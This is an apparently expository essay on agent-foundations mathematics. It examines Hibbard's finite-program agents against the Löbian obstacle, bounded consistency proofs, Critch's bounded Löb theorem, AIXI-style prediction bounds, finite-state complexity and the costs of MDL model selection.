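The agent can still trust a successor with weaker axioms. Let T0 be Peano arithmetic, let T1 add the axiom that whatever T0 proves about the goal is true, and continue this way up to T10. An agent with T10 can approve a successor with T9, which can approve one with T8, and so on. The tenth successor has only T0 and cannot approve a successor by this method. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways around the obstacle, but they say these only partly address the underlying puzzles.

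Yudkowsky expected the objection that real agents always have limited resources, and he answers it with an analogy to chess. He argues that anyone who cannot say how to play perfect chess with unlimited computing power is confused about the game and so has no hope of building a real chess program. He admits that self-modification may not be like chess in this respect. If Hibbard is right, the two do differ, because the Löbian obstacle comes from the infinite setting and would not arise for an agent that reasons about a finite world.

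Hibbard also doubts that proof can give these agents the certainty they are meant to have. A proof about the outside world depends on the agent's prior and on the reliability of its memory, so he considers it no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This argument is convincing for predictions about the world, but less so for the agent's own code, where the main uncertainty is whether the hardware works.

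### Why Hibbard thinks the obstacle disappears

Hibbard's main argument is that a successor and its environment have finitely many states. Any statement about them therefore belongs to a theory with a finite domain, and such a theory is consistent. He then gives three reasons why Gödel's second theorem does not carry over to these theories:

- The theorem is about the statement that no number encodes a proof of a contradiction. A finite domain has too few numbers to encode all proofs, so the theory cannot express its own consistency.
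- Gödel's argument requires certain technical conditions to hold for the provability of all statements, and a finite domain cannot express these conditions either.
- An agent can forget the early lines of a proof while it works on later ones. It can therefore prove statements whose complete proofs would not fit in the memory of the whole world and so have no number.

Hibbard adds that he has not been able to find a counterpart of Gödel's theorems for finite domains.

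These reasons show that Gödel's argument does not apply as it stands, but they don't give the agent a way to trust its successor. If the agent's theory cannot express "whatever these axioms prove is true", the agent cannot use that claim as step 2 of its argument. We can see from outside the theory that a theory true of some finite domain must be consistent. But consistency is a claim about proofs of every length, which, according to Hibbard, the finite theory cannot express.

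The agent could also check case by case that the successor achieves the goal in every possible environment. This requires no trust in proofs, but an agent that could do it would hardly need a successor. Hibbard expects real agents to search for ordinary proofs instead, starting from axioms that define the domain by equations and procedures. He says that such an agent could never prove a contradiction, because the theory of a finite domain is consistent. That holds only if the axioms are true of the domain. If two of the equations disagree about even one case, the agent can prove anything. Hibbard compares checking the equations to checking any other algorithm, which seems fair, but it means that the designers have to establish consistency.

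An agent that searches for ordinary proofs also needs to know only that proofs of a limited length are trustworthy. Even if the agent could use all 10^124 bits of the universe in each of the 3 × 10^62 time steps in a trillion years, it could write at most about 3 × 10^186 bits of proof. A domain with numbers of up to 10^187 bits could encode every such proof, and Hibbard accepts any larger finite limit. The theory could then express the claim that no proof of up to this length leads to a contradiction. Whether this helps the agent depends on how long the claim would take to prove.

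### What a theory can prove about its own short proofs

Logicians have studied this question for arithmetic. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof of at most n symbols derives a contradiction from a theory's axioms. If Con(n) is true, the theory can prove it by checking every text of at most n symbols. But there are at least 2^n such texts, or about 10^301 for n = 1,000. Pudlák (2016), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, reviews what is known about shorter proofs of Con(n).

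Harvey Friedman showed in 1979 that the shortest proof of Con(n) in the theory itself has at least n^ε symbols, for some ε > 0. He asked whether a proof of polynomial length exists, and Pudlák later found one for a wide range of theories, including Peano arithmetic. For certain theories with finitely many axioms, and a convenient proof system, the shortest proof has between n / (log n)^2 and n symbols, up to constant factors.

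The proof can be this short because a text of n symbols contains only statements of limited complexity. A theory of this kind can define truth for these statements, though not for all its statements. It can then prove that the axioms are true and that each rule preserves truth, and therefore that no proof of n symbols can end in a contradiction.

The lower bound comes from a limited version of Gödel's construction. Let G(n) be a statement that G(n) itself has no proof of at most n symbols. If it had such a proof, the theory would have proved a falsehood. So if the theory proves only truths, G(n) is true, and every proof of it has more than n symbols. Since a short argument leads from Con(n) to G(n), Con(n) cannot have a very short proof either.

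A theory can therefore prove that its own proofs up to any chosen length contain no contradiction, but the proof of this gets longer as the chosen length increases. An agent that wants to build a successor with the same axioms can limit the successor's proofs to n symbols and then prove that no contradiction will occur within that limit. But if this approval takes more than n symbols, an agent can approve only successors that use shorter proofs than the approval itself. A series of agents might then have to accept shorter and shorter proofs instead of weaker and weaker axioms. The known lower bound on the approval's length is slightly below n, so it doesn't show that this must happen. Even if it does happen, an agent that spends a year on the approval could still build a successor that spends an hour on each decision.

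A successor with stronger axioms is probably much harder to approve. Pudlák conjectures that if a theory T proves that S is consistent, then S cannot prove Con(n) for T with proofs of polynomial length. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) discusses the standard example, in which T is S plus the axiom that S is consistent. The conjecture will probably stay open for a long time, because a proof would also settle P versus NP. Some new axioms avoid this difficulty. Pudlák reports an unpublished result by Pavel Hrubeš, who constructed true axioms that a theory cannot prove but can show, with short proofs, to be free of short contradictions.

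*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers what such conjectures would mean for someone who accepts only proofs of a practical length, in a system weaker than Peano arithmetic. Any proof we could show her would exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she might still think it worth looking for a contradiction. Hibbard's agent would be in a similar position if it had to judge a successor that reasons with Peano arithmetic.

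These results also provide an argument for keeping infinite sets. If T proves that S is consistent for proofs of every length, it can prove Con(n) for S by substituting a particular n into the general statement, and the length of this proof grows only like log n. For n = 10^100, the number takes 333 binary digits, so the proof needs a few hundred symbols on top of the general one. Under the lower bound of n / (log n)^2, S would need around 10^95 symbols, up to a constant factor. A statement about all numbers can therefore shorten proofs about particular numbers. Hibbard lets agents use Peano arithmetic to answer people's mathematical questions, but recommends finite logic for proving that the agents' actions achieve their goals, which would give up the short proofs where they might be most useful.

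Pudlák's theorems are all about theories that describe infinitely many numbers, despite the phrase "finite domain" in his paper's title. He uses the phrase because he limits the length of proofs and computations, and he remarks that "exponential domain" might be more precise. So Hibbard can accept all these theorems without giving up his claim.

The argument about G(n), however, doesn't depend on infinity. Suppose the axioms are true of a finite domain large enough to encode proofs of n symbols and to describe which are valid. If G(n) had a proof of at most n symbols, it would be true, and so it would have no such proof. G(n) is therefore true, and all its proofs are longer than n symbols. Checking every case will eventually prove it, so the theory is still complete, but an agent limited to proofs of n symbols will never prove it, however well it searches. This is a finite counterpart of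 Gödel's first theorem. Hibbard could easily accept it, since he already says that an agent with limited memory will leave some truths unproved. How long a proof of Con(n) must be in such a domain is a separate question, which Pudlák's bounds do not answer.

### Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for agents that can search only for proofs of a limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a limit on the length of proofs. Suppose that a system proves the following for all k at once:

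if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true.

Then the system proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. The limit f(k) has to grow fast enough for the system to write out proofs about its own proofs. Critch expects that, for practical systems, any f(k) that grows faster than log k is enough.

His main example is a program called FairBot, which plays the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the game, each program can read the other's code. FairBot searches for a proof, at most k characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

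When FairBot plays a copy of itself, both programs cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because each program seems to be waiting for the other, so one would expect both searches to fail. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and none gave the right answer with a valid argument. Let p(k) be the statement that both programs cooperate. FairBot's code guarantees that if p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, then p(k) is true, and the system can prove this for all k from the code. By Critch's theorem, it can then prove p(k) for every k above the threshold. The general proof has a fixed length, and applying it to a particular k adds only about log k characters, so for large k the proof is short enough for both programs to find.

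The same theorem makes it harder for an agent to trust a successor. Let p(k) be the statement that the action the successor takes under the limit k achieves the goal. If the agent could prove, for all k at once, that the successor's proofs of p(k) are trustworthy, it could also prove p(k) for every k above the threshold. The agent can therefore give a general proof of trust only when it can already prove p(k) without one. So Löb's theorem still applies to agents that can write only short proofs. The agent can avoid this obstacle by choosing one value of k, because it can then prove that the successor's proofs are trustworthy by checking all the proofs up to that length. It has to repeat this check for each limit.

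Critch's theorem does not apply to Hibbard's logic either. It requires a system, such as Peano arithmetic, that can represent every computable function and has a name for every k. In a finite domain, k has a largest value. Critch does not calculate the threshold, and if it is above that value, the theorem has no consequences within the domain. He shows that the obstacle remains even with a limit on the agent's proofs, but Hibbard also limits the numbers that the proofs can be about.

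FairBot would fit Hibbard's definition of a finite program, because the length of its search is set in advance. But the easiest way to find out what it does is through a short proof about infinitely many values of k. Establishing the same thing by running the program would require going through an astronomical number of texts.

### Undecidability in practice

Engineers who verify software prove facts about programs all the time, and undecidability rarely stops them. Turing's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but these engineers only need one that works for the programs they write, and they can write programs that are easy to check.

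Suppose a program keeps a number x, which starts at 4, and at each step it either adds 2 to x or doubles it, depending on its input. We can show that x is never 7 by sorting its possible values into even and odd, without following each one. Adding 2 to an even number or doubling it gives an even number, so x is always even. Such methods sometimes fail to settle a question. For instance, x can never be 2, because it starts at 4 and only grows, but knowing that x is even isn't enough to show this.

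This proof works whether the program has unlimited memory or only 300 bits. With 300 bits, x may start again from 0 when it becomes too large, but subtracting 2^300 from an even number leaves an even number. Checking all 2^300 configurations would be impossible. The program is easy to analyse because its rules are simple, and the limit on its memory makes no difference.

Some critics of research on the Löbian obstacle conclude that a self-modifying agent could work in the same way, by requiring a proof of safety for every change and choosing only changes whose proofs are easy to find. Defenders of the research reply that current tools follow the details of a particular program, but an agent may want to approve a successor that will design further successors by methods nobody has yet discovered. The agent then has no details to follow and needs a general reason to believe that the successor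 will reason correctly, which is where Löb's theorem applies. The critics seem right about an agent that replaces one component with another that has to meet the same specification, but the defenders have the better case when the successor is free to redesign everything.

The critics also point out that people predict their own behaviour fairly well without proving anything. An agent could do the same with probabilities, which AIXI and Hibbard's own agent already use. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their goals and methods in their successors, and Yudkowsky and Herreshoff considered this an open problem at the time. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of this kind for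 agents that maximise expected utility. This approach avoids the obstacle by giving up the demand for proof, so it does not require a finite domain.

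## What prediction loses when every program is finite

AIXI and Hibbard's agent both choose their actions by predicting what will follow. Switching to finite programs makes these predictions only slightly worse in any world that a finite program describes. The guarantee behind AIXI's predictions comes from a property called dominance, which does not depend on infinite tapes.

### Why a mixture makes few mistakes

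The mixture over a class of programs gives a string x the probability ξ(x), a sum with one term, 2^-|q| × P(x | q), for each program q in the class. None of the terms is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of them:

ξ(x) ≥ 2^-|q| × P(x | q), for every q in the class.

The mixture dominates q, which means it gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that q gives it, however long the string is.

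If a 100-bit program q produces the actual sequence without using random numbers, P(x | q) stays at 1, so ξ(x) never falls below 2^-100. ξ(x) is also the product of the probabilities that the mixture gave to the actual bits as they came, so it at least halves whenever the mixture gives the actual bit a probability of one half or less. The mixture can therefore make this mistake at most 100 times, even if the sequence never ends.

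Hutter derives a bound that also counts small errors. If the mixture gives the actual bit probability p, its error is 1 − p, and (1 − p)^2 is never more than −½ ln p. Over all steps, the terms −½ ln p add up to −½ ln of the product of the probabilities, which is at most ½ × ln 2 × 100, or about 34.7. An endless series of squared errors can stay within this bound only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the mixture eventually becomes almost certain of each next bit.

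Solomonoff proved a similar bound for worlds with real randomness, where the error is the gap between the mixture's probability and the true one. Hutter extends it to decisions, where each prediction leads to a loss between 0 and 1. His bound has the same form as the one for the speed prior S_Kt, 2D + 2√(LD), but D is now ln 2 times the length of the true program in bits, so it doesn't grow with the data. For a program of 100 bits and an L of one million, the bound is about 16,800, or 1.7 per cent of L.

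*On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (Hutter, 2003) gives the same inequality for every class whose members can be listed. Hibbard's finite programs form such a class, so a mixture over them has the same bounds. Only the length of the true program may change, because the program may need extra bits to declare its memory.

### Why the mixture is not a finite program

A predictor with a fixed memory cannot dominate all the machines of its own size. For example, a two-state machine can start by predicting 0 and then always predict that the last bit will repeat. On the sequence 101010..., it predicts 0 whenever the next bit is 1 and 1 whenever the next bit is 0, so it is wrong at every step, even though another two-state machine can produce this sequence by alternating.

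For any predictor with S states, we can build a world with the same S states that always writes the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The world then moves to the state that the predictor enters when it reads this bit. After n steps, the predictor has assigned the sequence a probability of at most 2^-n, while the world's own program assigns it a probability of 1. As n grows, the ratio of these probabilities falls below every fixed positive fraction, so the predictor does not dominate the machines with S states.

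The mixture over all machines with at most S states dominates each of them, so it must have more than S states. For example, a mixture over every program small enough to fit in the universe would itself be too large to fit. A mixture over all finite programs needs more memory than any program in it, so no fixed amount of memory is enough.

Running even a small part of the mixture at once takes a lot of memory. If each of the 2^100 strings of 100 bits were a program with 300 bits of memory, a predictor that kept them all running would need about 4 × 10^32 bits. It could use far less memory by storing the history and rerunning the programs one at a time, but the stored history would grow with every observation.

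The same thing happens with limits on time, as the speed priors showed. Hutter remarks that no predictor computable within time t is universal for all predictors computable within t, and that a best agent for a given time limit may not exist either. A mixture over time-limited programs needs far more time than any one of them because it has to run them all.

AIXI's mixture belongs to its own class only because the class includes probabilities that a computation can approach from below without ever showing how close it has come. A program can't reliably defeat such a predictor by writing the less likely bit, since no program can be sure which bit that is. Hutter proves that no predictor whose probabilities one can compute to any desired accuracy dominates all computable probability distributions. AIXI's mixture is therefore not computable, whereas a mixture over Hibbard's programs is, although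 it lies outside its own class. For prediction, Hutter considers computability more important than belonging to the class, which favours Hibbard's choice.

Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, applies the argument to the length of programs. For every computable predictor, some sequence defeats it at every step, and the shortest program for this sequence is at most a constant number of bits longer than the predictor. A predictor that eventually gets every sequence with a program of up to n bits right must therefore be about n bits long itself. (Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 will succeed on any sequence that ends in zeros for ever, however complicated its beginning.)

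Legg also constructs a predictor that is only slightly longer than n bits. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and copies one that matches the sequence so far. Some of these programs stop producing output, and no general test can identify them, so the predictor's code includes the number of programs that continue forever. The predictor then waits until that many have produced the next bit.

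Hibbard's programs always produce their next output, so a predictor for them does not need this number. A short predictor can try the finite programs that use no random numbers in order, predicting with the first one that fits the bits seen so far and moving to the next one that fits whenever a prediction is wrong. It eventually learns every sequence that such a program can produce, no matter how long the program is. Legg's limit does not rule this out, because the predictor's memory grows as it works. The sequence that defeats it also needs growing memory, so no finite program can produce that sequence.

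### Descriptions by finite transducers

All these bounds depend on program length, which depends on the programming language. For Turing machines, the invariance theorem limits the difference in program length between two languages to a constant. In *Finite state complexity*, Calude, Salomaa and Roblot (2011) ask how much of this invariance remains when finite machines replace Turing machines.

A finite transducer reads its input one bit at a time. Its current state and the input bit determine which string it writes, possibly an empty one, and which state it enters next. A description of a string x consists of a transducer and an input that makes it write x. The finite-state complexity of x is the length in bits of its shortest description, counting both the transducer's code and the input.

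One transducer writes 01 when it reads a 1 and nothing when it reads a 0. Its code is 8 bits long, so 0101 has a 10-bit description, consisting of the code and the input 11. This is longer than the 4-bit string itself, but 50 repetitions of 01, which are 100 bits long, have a description of only 58 bits.

No transducer can imitate all the others. Suppose a transducer U could read the code of any transducer, followed by its input, and write what that transducer would write. For each number i, there is a transducer that writes i zeros for every 0 it reads. U has finitely many states, so the codes for two different numbers, say 5 and 9, must leave it in the same state. From then on, U writes the same output for the same input, but it should write 5 zeros for every 0 in one case and 9 in the other. The difference between the required outputs grows with the length of the input, so whatever U wrote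 while reading the codes cannot make up for it.

Calude and colleagues nevertheless prove an invariance theorem. For any transducer, the complexity of a string x is at most the length of the shortest input that makes the transducer write x, plus the length of the transducer's code. The proof takes one line because the definition already minimizes this sum over all transducers. The transducer that copies its input has an 8-bit code, so a string's complexity is at most its length plus 8.

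This upper limit also makes the measure computable, just as the lookup table does for Hibbard's most likely model. Finding the complexity of a 10-bit string requires trying only descriptions of at most 18 bits, and every transducer stops when its input ends. There are fewer than 2^19 (about 524,000) such descriptions, and the number of candidates doubles with each further bit of the string.

The theorem compares transducers within one encoding, but it does not compare different ways of encoding transducers as bits, which is closer to a choice of programming language. Calude and colleagues tabulate complexities for two encodings, and the string 00000 has complexity 11 in one and 20 in the other. They say one can construct encodings whose complexities differ by an arbitrarily large amount, and they had no general theorem to limit the difference.

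Shen (2017), in *Automatic Kolmogorov complexity and normality revisited*, reaches a similar result with a different definition, which fixes the automaton and counts only the length of the input. An automaton that writes c ones for each bit it reads can describe a string of n ones with about n/c bits. An automaton with a larger c needs fewer bits, and the difference grows with n, so no automaton is optimal even up to a constant.

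Transducers can need much longer descriptions than Hibbard's programs for some simple strings. The transducer complexity of a string of n zeros grows like √n, because a transducer that writes long blocks has a long code, while one that writes short blocks needs a long input. For a million zeros, the bounds in the paper give between 2,000 and about 4,000 bits. One of Hibbard's programs can store the number one million in a 20-bit counter and print a zero that many times. The program's text does not have to list the counter's states, whereas a transducer's code does.

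A limit on the number of states would make transducers weaker still. Calude, Salomaa and Roblot (2010), in *Finite-State Complexity and the Size of Transducers*, prove that for every n there is a string whose shortest descriptions all need more than n states. Their string repeats each of 2n + 1 different blocks m^2 times. A transducer with n states has only 2n transitions, too few to give each block its own, so describing the string with it takes more than m^2/2 bits. A larger transducer can describe the same string in a number of bits that grows only in proportion to m. However, an exhaustive search found that one state is enough for every string of up to 23 bits.

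### Translating between finite languages

Hibbard's programs also lack a universal interpreter, because an interpreter must declare its memory before it starts and cannot run a program that needs more. The following estimate of the resulting translation overhead is a new, unpublished calculation.

Let A and B be two languages for finite programs, and take a program in B that declares m bits of memory. To translate it into A, we write an interpreter for B in A and attach the program's text. Most of the interpreter is the same for every program and takes c bits. The attached program already contains m, but the interpreter must declare its arrays before it can read the program, so its own text must also include the size of its memory. Writing m in binary, in a form that shows where the number ends, takes about log2(m) + 2 log2(log2(m)) bits. The interpreter needs no separate number for its time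 limit, because a program with m bits of memory that always finishes its cycle must do so within 2^m steps.

The translation therefore adds about c + 43 bits for a program with a gigabyte of memory, and about c + 430 bits for one with Hibbard's limit of 10^124 bits. If A allows sizes in the form 2^k, the interpreter can round its memory up to the next power of two and encode only k. Even at Hibbard's limit, k is 412, which takes about 15 bits.

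Without a common limit on memory, no constant bounds how much longer a program can be in A than in B. B might have a short notation for towers of powers, such as 2^(2^(2^10)), while A has only ordinary binary numbers, so some programs would be short in B and enormously long in A. A common limit restores an invariance theorem, with a constant of at most about c + 430. In a world that follows a program without random numbers, the bound on the mixture's mistakes then rises by at most this constant, however long the agent lives.

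The fixed part c can still be large, and for some purposes its effect never becomes negligible. For example, Hibbard showed in 2009 that a suitable universal machine can make Legg and Hutter's intelligence score depend almost entirely on any one environment.

One such machine runs the chosen environment when given the one-bit program 1, and requires 20 zeros in front of every other program. The chosen environment then has weight one half, and all the other programs together have weight at most 2^-20, or about one millionth. An agent that earns 0.9 in the chosen environment scores between 0.45 and 0.450001, whatever it does elsewhere.

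The same construction works in a language for finite programs, so finite memory does not make the intelligence score less arbitrary. The construction affects prediction much less in this example, because making every other program 20 bits longer raises the limit on mistakes by only 20. Further learning does not reduce the effect on the intelligence score, because the score's weights stay fixed.

### An experiment with weaker machines

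In *Coding-theorem Like Behaviour and Emergence of the Universal Distribution* (2017), Zenil, Badillo and colleagues tested how far the bias toward simple strings that underlies AIXI's prior also appears in weaker machines. A universal Turing machine running random programs prints strings with short descriptions far more often than others. The researchers counted how often four kinds of machine or grammar produce each string of up to 12 bits, and compared the rankings.

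A context-free grammar is a set of rules that build strings by replacing one symbol at a time, regardless of the symbols around it. A linear-bounded automaton is a Turing machine that can use only the part of the tape that holds its input.

| Model | What the researchers ran | Different strings produced |
|---|---|---|
| Finite transducers | All valid descriptions of 8 to 22 bits | 294 or 1,038, depending on the scoring method |
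| Context-free grammars | 40,000 grammars, tested on 1,302 strings | 496 |
| Linear-bounded automata | Turing machines with 4 states, stopped after 27, 54 or 81 steps | 847, 1,225 and 1,286 |
| Turing machines | Machines with 4 states, run for up to 107 steps | 1,302 |
| Turing machines | Machines with 5 states | Almost all of the 8,190 possible strings |

Even the transducers produced simple strings much more often than complex ones. Of the 4,194,304 22-bit strings, 46,332 were valid descriptions, and 78 per cent of these produced the empty string. The string 0000 appeared about 250 times as often as 0001.

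The rankings came closer to those of the Turing machines as the models became more powerful. For transducers, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, levelled off below 0.9, while the time-limited Turing machines could reach 1. Zenil and colleagues conclude that algorithmic probability, the theory behind AIXI's prior, accounts for up to 60 per cent of the preference for simplicity in the weakest models. Each model also failed to produce the most random strings that the next more powerful one produced.

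The correlation of 1 is less impressive than it looks, because the linear-bounded automata in this experiment were ordinary Turing machines with a limit on time rather than memory. Every 4-state machine that halts does so within 107 steps, so with that limit the supposedly weaker model is the same as the full set of 4-state machines. The test of the grammars was also uneven, because it checked only strings that the 4-state machines had already produced.

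Zenil and colleagues treat the transducer measure as independent of the encoding up to a constant, but Calude and colleagues say that two encodings can differ by any amount. The result for transducers might therefore depend on the encoding.

For Hibbard's proposal, the experiment's main limitation is that it never used an infinite tape. A machine that stops within 107 steps can visit at most 108 cells, so a finite program with modest memory could reproduce everything the 4-state machines did. The experiment shows that very weak models already share much of the bias toward simple strings, but it cannot show what unlimited memory adds. It also measured only how often strings appear, not how well the models predict.

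### Worlds outside the finite class

Hutter calls it essential to his convergence results that the true world belongs to the predictor's class. If it does not, the mixture need not approach the true probabilities. Dominance still compares it with every program in the class, however, because the inequality holds for any string, whatever produced it. Taking logarithms gives

−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 P(x | q) + |q|.

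The surprise of a bit is −log2 of the probability assigned to it, so a bit predicted with probability one half adds 1 to the total. Suppose the best finite approximation to an infinite world is a program 1,000 bits long, with a total surprise of 500,000 over the first million bits. The mixture predicts nearly as well, because its total surprise exceeds the program's by at most the program's length in bits, and so is at most 501,000.

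Champernowne's sequence consists of the whole numbers in binary, written one after another: 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on. A short program for a Turing machine can print it for ever, but a finite program without random numbers cannot, because its output must eventually repeat in a cycle and this sequence never does. A finite program can still approximate the sequence, and the approximation can be very good.

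But a finite program with an m-bit counter gets the first (m − 1) × 2^m + 1 bits of the sequence right. That is about 20 million bits with a 20-bit counter and more than 10^124 with a 404-bit counter. Specifying the number 404 adds only about 15 bits to the length of the counting routine. Over those 10^124 bits, a mixture over Hibbard's programs would therefore make at most about L + 15 mistakes, where L is the length of the counting routine in bits.

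In some other infinite worlds, the mixture would never predict better than chance. Since the mixture is computable to any accuracy, a Turing machine with unlimited memory can calculate its predictions and keep writing the bit to which the mixture gives the lower probability, up to a small approximation error. In such a world, AIXI's mixture would make at most as many mistakes as the world's program has bits. Restricting the class to finite programs therefore makes prediction worse, but only if the universe can supply unlimited memory. In a finite universe, a finite program describes the world, and the bounds apply.

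An agent with fixed memory is in a worse position than the mixture. Champernowne's sequence follows a rule simple enough for a child to continue it with pencil and enough paper, but it is also normal, so every block of k bits appears with frequency 2^-k, as in fair coin tosses. Shen proves that a sequence is normal exactly when no finite automaton can compress it in the long run, and Calude and colleagues cite a matching result that no finite-state gambler can win by betting on such a sequence. The agent may follow the counting for a while, but once the numbers outgrow its memory, it can do no better in the long run than treat the bits as coin tosses.

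## Can a bounded agent keep one coherent set of beliefs?

An agent's beliefs are coherent if all its predictions come from a single prior conditioned on its observations. To condition, the agent drops every history its observations rule out and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. AIXI conditions by definition, but Hibbard's agent does not, because it adopts the most likely model and ignores the other programs' predictions. Even an agent designed to condition would sometimes lack the memory to do so, and an agent that is part of its world may not have the true world in its prior.

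### When the most likely model changes

Suppose Hibbard's agent considers only two programs. One is 10 bits long and tosses a fair coin in each cycle, and the other is 12 bits long and always prints 0. The agent starts with the coin program because it has four times the prior weight. Each 0 halves the probability that the coin program gives to the history, while the other program still gives it probability 1. The two programs' scores are equal after two 0s, and after three the agent switches to the program that always prints 0.

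Before the first bit, the agent's model implied that after a run of three 0s, the fourth bit would have a one-half probability of being a 0. Conditioning on the run would have kept that probability, but after seeing the run, the agent is certain that the fourth bit will be a 0. A mixture of the two programs gives a fourth 0 a probability of 5/6 after the run, the same conditional probability it implied from the start. If the fourth bit is a 1, Hibbard's agent has seen something to which it gave a probability of zero. Conditioning cannot handle such an event, and the agent returns to the coin program.

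A bookmaker who knows the agent's rule can make it lose money for certain, using only bets that it considers fair when it accepts them:

1. Before the first bit, the agent sells the bookmaker a ticket for 0.5. The ticket pays 1 if the fourth bit is a 0, but the agent refunds the price and cancels the ticket unless the first three bits are all 0s.
2. They also make a side bet. The agent receives 7/16 if the first three bits are all 0s and pays 1/16 otherwise, which is fair if the run has a probability of 1/8.
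3. If the run occurs, the agent buys the ticket back for 1, because it is now certain that the ticket will pay.

The agent loses 1/16 whether the run occurs (0.5 + 7/16 − 1 = −1/16) or not (it pays 1/16 on the side bet). Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. It would not work against an agent that used the mixture, because that agent would price the ticket at 5/6 both before and after the run.

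The problem arises only because the agent looks more than one step ahead. Any rule for predicting the next bit defines a single prior over whole sequences, because multiplying its successive predictions gives the probability of each sequence. An agent that predicted only the next bit would therefore be coherent, at least until something happened that it had ruled out. But Hibbard's agent plans many cycles ahead with its current model, as if it would never adopt another.

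### The cost in prediction errors

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, worked out how much accuracy a predictor loses by relying on the most likely model. This is also the model with the minimum description length (MDL), counting the bits for the model and the bits for the data given the model. They assume that the true source of the data is in the predictor's class of models and has prior weight w. At each step, they square the difference between the predicted and the true probability of every possible symbol, and add up the expected squares over an endless sequence.

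The mixture's total error is at most ln(1/w). For Hibbard's rule, also called static MDL, the proven bound is 21/w. Both totals are finite, so both predictors converge to the true probabilities. If the true program is 20 bits long and w is 2^-20, the bound is 13.9 for the mixture and about 22 million for Hibbard's rule.

A variant called dynamic MDL searches for a new best model for each possible next symbol and compares the scores. In the two-program example, after three 0s, the best score for another 0 is four times the best score for a 1. The predictor therefore gives 0 a probability of 0.8, which is close to the mixture's 0.83, whereas Hibbard's agent is certain of a 0. The bound for this variant is 1/w + ln(1/w), or about a million in the 20-bit case, which is still exponentially worse than the mixture's.

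Poland and Hutter show that these bounds cannot be much lower in general. For example, an agent might consider 1,000 programs with equal weights. The true program prints 1s for ever, and each of the others switches from 1s to 0s at a different step. At each of the first 999 steps, one surviving program predicts a 0 and the rest predict a 1. All have the same score, so dynamic MDL gives each bit a probability of one half, and its total error is 499.5. The mixture adds up the weights of all the surviving programs, only one of which predicts a 0, so its total error is about 1.3. Under Hibbard's rule, the error depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it always picks the program that is about to change, it will be certain of a 0 and wrong 999 times in a row.

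A prior based on program length would help here, since a program that prints 1s forever needs no counter and should be shorter than competing programs. The same problem can still arise when the true program is as long as the many competing programs that have produced the same output so far.

In another of Poland and Hutter's examples, the true source is a fair coin, and the rivals are N coins whose biases approach one half, again with equal weights. The total error of static MDL is at least (N − 4)/84. With 100,000 rivals, that is about 1,190, compared with a bound of 11.5 for the mixture. But the error at toss n shrinks like 1/n for an extremely long time, so the predictor is never far wrong for long, and Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, their companion paper, notes that when the possible biases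 form a continuum, the losses of static MDL and the mixture behave similarly under suitable conditions, in particular with a specific prior.

Machine learning engineers often accept this risk already. Poland and Hutter point out that when engineers fit a neural network with a penalty for complexity and then predict with that network alone, they are using an approximation of static MDL. Engineers do this because using one model takes much less computation than using all of them, which is also what makes Hibbard's rule attractive.

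The choice of model may also never settle. Poland and Hutter construct two sources for which the probability of a 1 approaches certainty, while the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data keeps crossing its limiting value. With suitable prior weights, the most likely model changes at every step forever. The predictions still converge, because the two sources agree more and more closely about the next bit.

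### When the most likely model is the true one

Hibbard asks the harder question of whether the agent will find the true program itself. It may not, for the trivial reason that a shorter program might give every history the same probability as the true one. The agent would then always prefer the shorter program, and nothing it observes could show that this is a mistake.

He also describes a failure involving states that the world passes through once and never revisits. Suppose a world shows a 0 with probability 0.1 and a 1 with probability 0.9 in the first cycle, and tosses a fair coin in every later cycle. A rival program of the same length swaps the two first-cycle probabilities but is otherwise identical. In one case out of ten, the world starts with a 0, and the rival's score is then nine times that of the true program. No later observation can change this ratio, because the two programs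 agree about everything after the first cycle. The probability that the agent has the true model therefore never rises above 90 per cent.

In this example, the wrong model predicts the future perfectly. Poland and Hutter's theorem implies that this is expected when the agent only watches the world, because its predictions must then converge to the true ones. The error could still matter in Hibbard's approach, because he defines the agent's goals through the variables in its model, and two programs that make the same predictions can have different variables.

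His Proposition 4.2 limits the number of rivals that the agent has to consider. A rival 20 bits longer than the true program has about a millionth of its prior weight. To become the more likely model, it must give the history more than a million times the probability that the true program does. The rival's probabilities for all such histories add up to at most 1, so the chance that one of them occurs in the true world is less than one in a million. The weights of all programs also add up to at most 1. Therefore, for any ε above zero, there is a finite set of programs for which the chance that the most likely model lies outside the set is less than ε, however long the history is. The set can be enormous, but because it is finite, one can deal with the rivals in it one by one.

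Proposition 4.3 gives a way of doing so. It uses a statistic of the history that settles to one value if the true program produced the history and to a different value if the rival did. The probability that the rival is the most likely model then goes to zero. Suppose the true program tosses a coin that shows 1 with probability 0.6, and the rival's coin is fair. The statistic can be the share of 1s. After 10,000 tosses, its standard deviation is about 0.005 under either program, so the midpoint of 0.55 is about ten standard deviations from both averages. For programs of equal length, Hibbard's argument then gives an upper bound of about 2 per cent on the probability that the rival is the most likely model. The real figure is far lower, but any bound that shrinks to zero is enough for the proof.

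For programs with internal states, Hibbard uses the frequency of short sequences of actions and observations. These frequencies do not always have a single long-run value. For example, if a coin toss at the start determines whether the agent is locked forever in a bright room or a dark one, the share of bright images tends to 1 in half of all cases and to 0 in the other half.

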